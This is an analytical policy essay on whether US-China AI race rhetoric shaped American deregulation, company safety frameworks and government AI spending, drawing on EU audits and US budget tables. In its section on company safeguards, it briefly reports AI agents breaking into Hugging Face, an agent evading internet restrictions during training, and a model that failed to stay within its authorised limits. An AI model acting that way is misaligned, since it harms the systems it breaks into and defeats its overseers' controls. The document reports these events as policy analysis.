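President Trump did not mention China in the best-known reversal of American AI rules. On 20 January 2025 he revoked Biden's 2023 order on safe AI, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records, along with dozens of other Biden orders. In his order on AI dominance three days later, he complained of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and referred to competitiveness and national security only in general terms.

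Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share safety test results, but it did not make them wait for approval. Its reversal therefore reduced the information officials received more than it reduced the time companies had to spend on testing.

Others soon linked AI regulation to competition with China, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects several examples. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned in the same speech that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their militaries and intelligence services. A month later, OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

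OpenAI cited the target year in China's 2017 plan, so it was using China's leadership target to influence American policy. In the same submission, it asked for relief from US state AI laws. OpenAI would have benefited from that relief regardless of China's target, so the target looks more like a useful argument than a motive for the request.

Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation made the same argument in Congress, warning that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.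 A second attempt to pass a ban failed that autumn. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) notes that both parties and some governors had criticised these efforts.

Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he declared that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies could win only if they were free of "cumbersome regulation". He named no adversary. He also gave reasons unrelated to foreign rivals, such as the cost of complying with 50 states' rules and the claim that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination would force AI models to give false answers. He told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to deny some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

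That same month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. A government that mainly feared losing to China would have had more reason to restrict those chips than to attack Colorado's discrimination law. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology.

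Apart from any race with China, the industry has its own reasons to oppose state laws. Using its own assumptions, CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. At a December 2026 debate, its president, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state requirements would be especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

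### What happened to the state laws

Colorado weakened its AI law after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, mainly requires companies to give people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

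The December order may have contributed to that change, but Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024, and legislators had postponed it before Trump issued the order. The law also dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and had little to do with the safety margin for more capable systems.

The laws that do address powerful models have become stricter. California passed one in September 2025, and New York's governor signed another, the RAISE Act, in the same month as Trump's order. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

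The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers on audits, incident reports and openness about risk. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. She was also adding audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

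Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring the leading AI developers to have safety frameworks. Members of a new House caucus on AI safety say they want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Legislators can evidently accept the leadership target and still vote for stricter rules.

### Whether deregulation buys security

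Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the AI race. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help win it. He rejects all three assumptions on which the case for deregulation depends: that a faster country would keep its lead, that rules slow developers significantly, and that being ahead would make the country safer on balance.

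He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. A country that permanently gives up safety rules may therefore gain only a few months' advantage, and if every country reasons the same way, they all lose their protections without any of them gaining a lasting lead. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then to put biological weapons within reach of more people, and eventually to leave humans unable to control the most powerful systems.

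The argument about lasting leads is persuasive as long as rivals can catch up quickly. It would be weaker if AI began to speed up its own development, because a lead of a few months might then grow. The evidence that rules cost companies little is weaker, since much of the research Abiri cites concerns environmental regulation. Car makers had years to redesign their engines to meet emissions standards, whereas an AI company may lose customers if a safety test delays a release by two months.

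The claim that deregulation is mutual also depends on China loosening its rules, but China has tightened them. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. China began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025, and rules on humanlike interactive services took effect in July 2026. Much of this regulation concerns political content and user protection, so it doesn't show that Chinese laboratories are careful with their most capable systems. Still, Beijing has added rules while pursuing its own leadership target, and officials have not cited American deregulation as a reason to drop them.

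The usual reply to Abiri is that a careful country could lose its lead to a less careful one. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments because the leading countries will shape the rules for the technology. If a Chinese laboratory would take fewer safety precautions than an American one, an American rule that let the Chinese laboratory overtake its rival could make everyone less safe.

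The strength of this reply depends on how much delay the rule would cause and how far behind the rival is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. They learn partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and partly by copying techniques that American companies have already shown to work.

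Delaying releases may reduce the American lead over China less than it seems to. Suppose Chinese companies usually match an American model six months after its release, and an American company finishes a new model in January. If the company holds the model back until July for tests, its Chinese rivals cannot start learning from it until then, and their version might not arrive until the following January. The American company would still be about six months ahead. But its rivals would make some progress on their own in the meantime, and spies might steal the model before its release.

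Limits on development itself would reduce the lead more, though according to ChinaTalk they would probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes many times more computing power than the last. If a new generation of models needed ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall behind by about 30% of a generation.

The cost of safety tests is a poor argument against requiring them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a developer could copy the work of two leading outside testers for about $25 million a year, at a time when training a top model might cost $25 billion or more. That is about 0.1% of the training cost. People at AI laboratories suggested a figure nearer 1%, because they expected most of the cost to come from staff, complexity and delay. These are rough guesses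 about modest testing rules, and a long compulsory wait would cost far more.

Fear of China can also justify stricter rules. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, asked for tighter export controls, which restrict American companies. He called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

### How companies changed their safeguards

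Even before the largest changes of 2026, companies had begun to test their models less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, down from several months. People familiar with the work blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI, all American companies. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true, but testers of an earlier model said some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

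OpenAI also revised its safety framework that month to say it might relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Both companies made their caution depend on what rivals did, much as in the formal models where the leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger.

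The competitor that stops a leading AI company from pausing could in principle be Chinese, but the nearest competitors are American. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the most advanced work and that others will struggle to catch up. If Chinese laboratories are six months behind Anthropic and OpenAI is a few weeks behind, OpenAI is the rival that stops Anthropic from pausing.

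Later in 2026 both companies slowed some of their work. OpenAI announced two training pauses, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved a release.

| Month in 2026 | Company | Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | Its agents had broken into the platform Hugging Face |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and other work with tools on its most capable models | An agent in a training run had evaded internet restrictions |
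| September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks | The company wanted stronger safeguards first |

Each company was responding to the behaviour of its own systems or to doubts about its safeguards, and neither suggested that China had slowed down or promised to. Their decisions are evidence against the strongest claim about racing, that a developer in a country determined to lead will never stop. They are weaker evidence of a lasting change, since OpenAI slowed only after its agents had caused trouble.

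Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He pointed out that the AI companies had no such formal agreement, so a company that slowed alone could still lose its place.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way round that problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how dangerous a more capable group could be. He also warned that "commercial incentives" could drive a race to the bottom.

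His plan began with outside evaluators who would work inside each company, with access like an employee's, to check whether it followed its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of development, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

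The essay presents China mainly as a limit on how far the companies should slow down. Amodei claimed that coordinated pacing would preserve both "commercial advantage" and the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted any slowdown to come with controls on chip exports and stronger protection against the theft of models. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the plan a "Cold War tactic", and Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-owned newspaper, which described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development. A proposal to slow down can therefore look hostile if its author also promises to stay ahead.

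Critics at home were more concerned about the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives were dangerous and described a few companies as being in an outright race for market share and investors' money. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was ahead in that race, a lead it might keep if it persuaded everyone to slow down.

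Some AI workers have also blamed the companies. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in a June 2024 open letter that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives as they rushed towards self-improving superintelligence.

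On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In this voluntary accord, the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Because it covers several rivals at once, it could reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution for each of them. Trump signed it even though it does not restrain Chinese developers, so competition with China was not enough to rule out every safeguard. But nobody can enforce the promises, and the accord would not stop a signatory from releasing a model early.

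In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. He rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and asked Congress for a law on testing and the pace of development. The law would include an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve the next one, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. No company could legally shorten that safety margin to get ahead of another.

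OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing to cap how much more intelligent than humans an AI system could be, and to raise the cap as safety methods improved. They wanted the rules to cover the whole industry, because otherwise careful companies would lose to rivals that ignored the risks. But if competitors agree among themselves to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

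The November delay was a real but limited setback. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, but continued smaller research projects. The six-week delay is less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China, though it might be enough for OpenAI to pull ahead.

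Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to wait. Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that slowing down suits the laboratories because each new model costs far more than the last, and investors see a clearer route to profit if the companies spend less. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, but the rise can't be credited to the delay because a broker also recommended the shares that day and the company joined a major stock index.

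### A rival state or a rival company

Competition between companies seems to explain why each is reluctant to slow down alone, while competition with China seems to limit how long American companies, or their government, would be willing to slow down together. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly reads an earlier Anthropic proposal as a pause that would begin only if leading laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped under the same verified conditions.

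A single event can involve both rivalry between states and competition between companies. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The Chinese model apparently led OpenAI to release its own sooner, but Altman was responding to a product his customers could use, and he would have had the same reason if a company in Paris had built it. An earlier release also does not prove that OpenAI tested less.

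Company leaders also have an incentive to exaggerate the role of foreign rivals. A chief executive will get more sympathy for seeking lighter rules to beat China than to protect the company's profits. Rendall and colleagues note that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such statements show which arguments companies expect to work in Washington, but they are poor evidence of why a company shortened a test.

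Two experiments offer limited evidence, because neither tested a national target or studied the officials and executives who make the decisions. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They randomly assigned people to read an argument for staying ahead of China, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or none of these. The messages did little to change support for investing more in military AI or for cooperating with China, and many people favoured both. In the laboratory game by Fernández Domingos and Han, players took more risks after an opponent had done so, which resembles competition between companies as much as between states.

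The best evidence that leadership targets affect safety is Trump's refusal to support an industry-wide slowdown, which he explained by citing the American lead over China. Only a government could make a joint slowdown clearly legal and binding. If he had not been committed to that lead, he might have accepted the proposal, which the heads of the two leading companies supported. But he has opposed AI regulation on many other grounds, and he could have feared a Chinese lead even if neither country had an official target.

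Evidence about companies would have to come from inside them. The evidence would be strong if a laboratory cut its tests short soon after a government announced a target, when no rival was about to release a model and no new subsidy or rule accompanied the announcement. Test schedules, drafts of release decisions and messages between managers could show this. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic are well placed to see such records, though they could publish what they find only if their agreements with the company allow it.

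## Public accounts: whether governments spent what their targets implied

Governments publish budgets, and some have independent auditors, so it is easier to check whether spending followed a target than whether a company cut its tests short. The European Commission nearly met its first target for AI research and then fell behind, at least by its auditors' count. American federal spending on AI research grew quickly at first but levelled off far below the sum a national commission had urged. President Trump has since asked Congress to cut that spending, while also promising American dominance in AI.

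### From a pledge to a payment

In the United States, a pledged sum has to pass through four more stages. Congress first authorises a programme, often setting a maximum for its funding. Congress then passes a separate law, usually each year, that appropriates money and so gives an agency the legal power to spend it. The agency obligates the money when it signs a contract or awards a grant, and the Treasury pays the bills as the work proceeds. Politicians call the figure at any of these stages "investment", but only the last figure counts money that has been paid out.

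A legislature can authorise large sums and then not provide them. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised more money for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy and the standards institute NIST. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*, Congress then appropriated far less than the act allowed.

An agency can also hold on to money that Congress has already given it. In July 2026 members of a House committee asked Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. They also raised "very large discrepancies" between planned and actual allocations for 2026, as Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports. Kratsios said he wasn't aware of the details.

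In the European Union, member states and the European Parliament agree a seven-year budget and a law for each spending programme. The Commission then writes a work programme, invites applications through a "call", signs grants with the winners and pays them over several years. In its 2018 AI plan, the Commission envisaged €1.5 billion for facilities where companies could test AI products in realistic conditions. Five years later it had committed €110.8 million, about 7% of that, and the four facilities it had launched were still setting up.

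Many headline sums also include money the government does not have. In January 2024 the Commission announced a package of around €4 billion for AI start-ups and innovation. About a quarter of this was private investment that the Commission expected to attract with €100 million of public money. If that investment does not arrive, the total will fall short of the headline figure even if the Commission spends everything it promised.

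### The European Union's targets

The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) examines what followed the Commission's 2018 and 2021 AI plans. The 2018 plan's goal was to make the EU the world-leading region for "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI", so the auditors were checking spending on a leadership target.

The plans contained two sets of figures. One covered all AI investment in the EU, public and private, and was €20 billion in total for 2018 to 2020, then €20 billion a year for the following decade. The other covered research money from the EU's own budget, and was €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, then €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

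The auditors found the larger target too vague. The Commission had no documented analysis to justify €20 billion, and it did not specify how much should come from governments and how much from companies, or how to measure the total. It also did not agree a share with each member state. Of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey, only nine had set a target for public AI spending over several years. The plans also had no targets for results, such as new companies or products.

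The target was also out of date, because the Commission left it unchanged in 2021 even though AI investment had been growing quickly elsewhere. EU investment grew too, and exceeded the target for 2018 to 2020, but the gap with the United States, which the EU wanted to catch, more than doubled over the same period. The Commission could not track the gap after 2021, because it had asked its research centre for comparable data only for 2019 to 2021.

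The €20 billion target included private money, so exceeding it is also weak evidence of what governments did. The Commission's own contribution was supposed to be 7.5% of the total. Companies investing for their own reasons could have met most of the target without being influenced by it.

The Commission's own spending is a better test of whether public money followed the plan. The auditors counted €1.4 billion in research grants for 2018 to 2020, just short of the €1.5 billion target. About €0.2 billion of that went to recipients outside the EU. For 2021 and 2022 they counted another €1.4 billion, which was €0.6 billion below target. They blamed the shortfall mainly on the late start of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The EU did not adopt the programme until April 2021, and the first work programme followed in June, so the Commission signed very few AI grants that year.

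The European Commission disputed this in its reply, putting the figure for 2021 and 2022 at more than €3 billion, above its target of €1 billion a year. The auditors counted signed grants, while the Commission counted money "mobilised in the calls for proposals". A call published in late 2022 might lead to a grant in 2023, so timing could explain much of the disagreement.

The auditors and the Commission also identified AI projects differently. The auditors searched project titles for terms such as "machine learning", which would miss a cancer-screening project that relied on AI but did not mention it in the title. The Commission had tagged Horizon Europe projects for any use of AI. Its method probably catches more of the projects that use AI, but its total will rise as researchers in every field adopt AI tools, even if the Commission gives AI no extra priority. A total based on title searches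 can also rise without any change in priority if applicants put "artificial intelligence" in their titles because it is fashionable.

Support for AI companies arrived more slowly. The EU backed one scheme with a €100 million guarantee, which was supposed to lead to about €1.3 billion of investment in AI and blockchain firms over ten years. By the end of 2022, after about three years, the scheme had paid out €394 million, or 30% of the total. That pace was reasonable, but the money was poorly targeted. Of the 20 companies the auditors examined, 60% had not demonstrated a breakthrough in AI, and around half were based outside the EU.

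A second fund, run by the European Innovation Council, had paid AI companies only €43.8 million by the same date. The Commission admitted that this fund had a difficult start, but pointed to more than €440 million in grants and proposed investments for AI firms between 2021 and 2023. Again, the Commission was counting commitments, whereas the auditors had counted payments.

The newest European pledge, InvestAI, is much larger. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched it in February 2025, and it is the source of the €200 billion in the AI Continent Action Plan. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, leaving €50 billion as the public share. The Commission said its first contributions would come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, so at least at the start InvestAI redirected money the EU had already budgeted. The auditors reported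 before InvestAI was launched, but their main complaint about the €20 billion target, that nobody had settled who would pay what, also applies to the €50 billion.

### American research budgets since 2019

Before 2019, the American government had no consistent total for what it spent on AI research. Trump's order on AI leadership that February required one. NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networking, now publishes the figures in its *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, which starts with the budget request for the 2020 fiscal year (beginning October 2019). There are no earlier figures on the same basis, so nobody can say whether spending grew faster after the order.

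US funding for non-defence AI research grew fast at first. NITRD put the 2021 request at $1.5 billion, 34.4% more than Congress had provided for 2020, which implies about $1.1 billion for that year. By 2022, agencies reported spending $2.9 billion.

Some of this growth may be relabelling, because agencies were still learning how to classify their projects. The Computing Research Association's *NITRD Releases FY23 Supplement* (2022) describes drops in reported AI spending of $28 million at the NSF and $10 million at the Department of Energy's science office. The association couldn't tell whether the agencies had cut AI research or had only changed which projects they called AI.

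Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted much faster growth, with AI funding doubling annually to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. That would have been close to the funding for biomedical research, for which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) received $41 billion in 2020. The commission's *Accelerating AI Innovation* gives the starting point as just under $1 billion "spent" in 2020. NITRD's percentages suggest that the White House had requested this amount and that Congress provided about $1.1 billion, so even the commission seems to have mistaken a request for spending.

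The next table compares the commission's path with the budget. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the path as $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion in 2026. Each earlier year's figure is half the following year's. The budget figures come from successive NITRD editions. The newest, the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), includes the Pentagon's share, which the last three rows leave out.

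| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Non-defence AI research | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2 billion | $2.9 billion | Actual |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion | Actual |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion | Actual |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion | Estimated |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion | Requested |

The budget was ahead of the commission's path in 2022, but by 2025 it was about a fifth of what the commission wanted. The Atlantic Council describes a plateau of around $3.3 billion a year over four years. The table also shows a plateau, though spending reached $3.3 billion only at the end of it. Figures from different editions are only roughly comparable, because NITRD's earlier "nondefense" tables list a few small defence offices.

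The commission also wanted the Pentagon's budget for AI research to reach $8 billion a year by 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics. NITRD counts about $0.85 billion for the Pentagon that year, but its tables cover computing and networking research and probably leave out a good deal of weapons development. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how far the Pentagon fell short.

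Much of the civilian total also depends on judgement. In 2025 about 44% of the federal AI research in NITRD's tables came from programmes that were mainly about something else, such as robotics or data analysis. Agencies had to estimate how much of those programmes' work counted as AI.

NIH supplied more than half of this additional money, and it seems to have calculated its AI figure using fixed percentages. AI's share of its spending on large-scale data research was 40.3% in 2024, in 2025 and in the request for 2026. Its other large categories show the same pattern. If NIH does use fixed percentages, its AI figure rises and falls with its whole budget, whatever its managers decide about AI.

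### Dominance with a smaller request

Trump requested $2.8 billion for AI research, including the Pentagon's share, in his 2026 budget, the first full budget of his second term. That was a third less than the $4.2 billion NITRD estimates for 2025. NIH and the NSF accounted for about two-thirds of the proposed cut. NITRD nevertheless presented the request as support for the AI Action Plan and called it "targeted, coordinated, and performance-driven".

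NITRD offers two explanations for the drop. The first is that agencies usually spend more on priority research than the president requests. They do, but only slightly. NITRD put the non-defence request for 2024 at $3.09 billion, and agencies spent about $3.11 billion. For the following year, it reported a request of $3.32 billion and later an estimate of $3.34 billion. A gap of less than 1% can't explain a cut of a third. The second explanation, that agencies are looking for savings, is more plausible, because Trump wanted to shrink NIH and the NSF as a whole, and their AI research would have shrunk with them.

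Congress rejected most of these cuts and kept funding fairly stable at most science agencies, according to CSIS's *FY 2027 Proposed R&D Cuts* (2026). AI research spending for 2026 will therefore probably be well above the $2.8 billion request. The request is still relevant to the leadership target because it shows what the president wanted to spend while promising dominance.

The White House asked for similar cuts the next year. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives the 2027 request for the NSF as $4.0 billion, which is $4.8 billion less than Congress provided for 2026. NIST would lose more than half its budget, mostly because one-off projects that Congress had added would end, but its AI funding would rise from $56 million to $73 million. Most of the increase would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for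 dangerous capabilities and security weaknesses. The centre's budget would reach $27 million. The sums for testing are small, but a White House committed to dominance asked to increase them while cutting research funding.

At the July hearing, Kratsios also promised $5 billion for AI in science. This made the Genesis Mission, which Trump had announced in November 2025 without a budget, somewhat more concrete. But the money would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, so it would not add to what the government spends on science. The sum is also larger than the $4.0 billion Trump requested for the whole NSF and than all federal spending on AI research in 2025. To reach it, agencies would have to spread the money over several years, count projects they already fund or give up other research.

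### Why contracts show a boom

Federal contracts give a different impression. For the Brookings Institution study *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) collected contracts whose descriptions mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Their three batches cover periods of different lengths, so the last column of this table gives the average amount obligated per year.

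| Period | Obligated | Maximum possible value | Obligated per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | About $50 million |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | About $400 million |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | About $2.9 billion |

The maximum value, $91.8 billion, is what the government would pay if it used every option and placed every order that the contracts allow. Agencies had obligated only about 8% of that amount. The Pentagon accounted for nearly 99% of the maximum value.

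Denford and colleagues conclude that the growth strongly supports the Action Plan's aim of accelerating innovation, but the dates make it hard to attribute the growth to the plan. The last batch of contracts begins in September 2023, and the White House published the plan in July 2025, so agencies could have signed many of these contracts before then. The period also includes the first years after ChatGPT's release, when many large organisations were buying AI.

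A keyword search can also pick up contracts relabelled as AI, since sellers and officials choose the words. The study's counts are also inconsistent, with 657 Pentagon contracts in a 2024 batch of 489. Even so, relabelling is unlikely to explain all of a rise from $50 million to $2.9 billion a year.

Research budgets and contracts can move in different directions because they pay for different things. The NSF and NIH mostly give universities grants for research, and most of that money doesn't appear in contract databases. The Pentagon mostly buys software and services to use. A government could cut research grants while expanding contracts, and its officials could truthfully say that AI spending had fallen or risen, depending on which they counted. The two totals can't simply be added, because a military research contract might appear in both.

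This difference also matters for the racing argument, because a rival's defence ministry has more reason to worry about AI that the Pentagon is buying than about grants to university laboratories. If Chinese officials follow American spending, they would see from the contracts that military use of AI was growing quickly, regardless of what Trump did to the science budget.

### Other countries' pledges

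Britain is a clear case of a government promising money without budgeting for it. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government promised £800 million for a very powerful supercomputer in Edinburgh and another £500 million for AI computing. After Labour won the 2024 election, ministers shelved both, saying that their predecessors had announced the money without setting any aside. In June 2025 the Labour government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. A total based on announcements would therefore count the Edinburgh machine twice, even though it had not been built by mid-2025.

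A lack of private bidders delayed President Yoon's national computing centre in South Korea. The government invited bids twice in 2025 and received none. Firms disliked the terms, which gave public bodies a 51% stake. The government then reduced the public stake, and a group led by Samsung SDS bid that October.

President Lee's government has put more public money behind the top-three target, budgeting about 10 trillion won for AI in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before. The money has been appropriated, which goes a step further than a pledge, but the final accounts for 2026 are not due until 2027. Some of the increase may also come from ministries reclassifying existing projects as AI.

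France and Germany made the largest national pledges in the EU. France promised €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2022 and a further €1.5 billion for 2022 to 2025. Germany set aside €3 billion for 2019 to 2025 and added €2 billion in 2020. The European Court of Auditors lists these sums but did not check them, because it was auditing the Commission rather than national governments.

| Government | Date | Pledge or proposal | What followed |
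|---|---|---|---|
| EU, public and private | 2018 | €20 billion in 2018–2020 | Exceeded, while the gap with the US more than doubled |
| European Commission | 2018 | €1.5 billion for research in 2018–2020 | €1.4 billion in signed grants |
| European Commission | 2018 | €1 billion a year for research from 2021 | €1.4 billion in grants over two years; the Commission counts over €3 billion in calls |
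| European Commission | 2018 | €1.5 billion for testing facilities | €110.8 million committed by 2023 |
| EU, public and private | 2025 | €200 billion, of which €50 billion public | First EU money to come from existing programmes |
| US national commission | 2021 | $32 billion a year for research by 2026 (a recommendation) | About $3.3 billion in 2025 |
| United States | 2026 | $5 billion for AI in science | To come from existing agencies |
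| United Kingdom | 2023 | £1.3 billion for computing | Shelved in 2024; up to £750 million promised in 2025 |
| South Korea | 2024 | 2 trillion won computing centre, partly private | No bids in two tenders; one bid in October 2025 |

The governments in this table came closest to their spending targets when the money was modest, public and already in the budget of an existing programme. The Commission nearly met its €1.5 billion target because Horizon 2020, its research programme at the time, was already running and had money to distribute. Pledges that needed a new programme, a new building or a private partner were late or fell through.

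### Whether the money was additional

An audit can establish that money followed a target, but it is harder to establish whether the money would have been spent without the target. The Commission gave €1.4 billion to AI research after its 2018 plan. Researchers were turning to machine learning anyway, and many of them would have won EU grants for it whatever the plan said, though the auditors did not estimate how many.

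As one test of whether the plans had persuaded companies to invest, the auditors checked whether companies paid a larger share of the cost of AI projects than of other projects. Under Horizon 2020, the EU paid 74% of the cost of AI projects, against 78% for the programme as a whole. The auditors considered this difference too small to matter, and found little indication that the plans had raised private funding for AI research.

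The European Commission replied that most of its AI grants are for early-stage research, which it funds in full, so any private investment would come later and outside the grant. This is a fair objection to the measure, but the evidence for later investment is weak. Two partnerships with industry reported that companies had invested €2.5 billion in robotics and €2.3 billion in big data, more than their targets. The auditors couldn't verify either figure because both relied on an anonymous survey. For the partnership that replaced them, the Commission set a target of only €1.3 billion.

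The 2018 plan may have had more effect on other governments' strategy documents. The auditors call it instrumental in triggering national AI strategies, and the Commission counts 23 of them. But five of the ten member states that had a strategy by the June 2019 deadline (including Britain, then still a member) had published it before the EU plan came out. Four other member states still had none in mid-2023.

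Governments can also increase AI spending without increasing total research spending. The NSF, for example, could fund its part of the $5 billion by supporting fewer chemistry projects. A leadership target may work mainly in this way, by shifting more of a fixed budget to AI. To detect this in the accounts, an auditor would have to track what agencies stopped funding as well as what they started funding, and neither the European auditors nor NITRD has done so.

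Public research money is a small part of what the American target covers. CSIS puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024, over 30 times the federal research budget for non-defence AI. A foreign government would therefore learn little from a cut at the NSF about whether America was speeding up. In China, much state money reaches companies through subsidies and government guidance funds, which a research budget would not include.

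## Statistical studies of China: whether targeted firms and cities invested more

Beijing's targets reach Chinese companies mostly through provincial and city governments, which pay subsidies, sell cheap land and run investment funds. Economists can therefore compare hundreds of cities and thousands of firms, which they couldn't do with a single national budget. They have found that local governments have followed central priorities more closely since 2013, and that firms linked to one large industrial plan received more money for innovation. The evidence that the plans raised total investment is much weaker, and none of it isolates the effect of the 2017 AI plan.

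### How a central plan becomes local money

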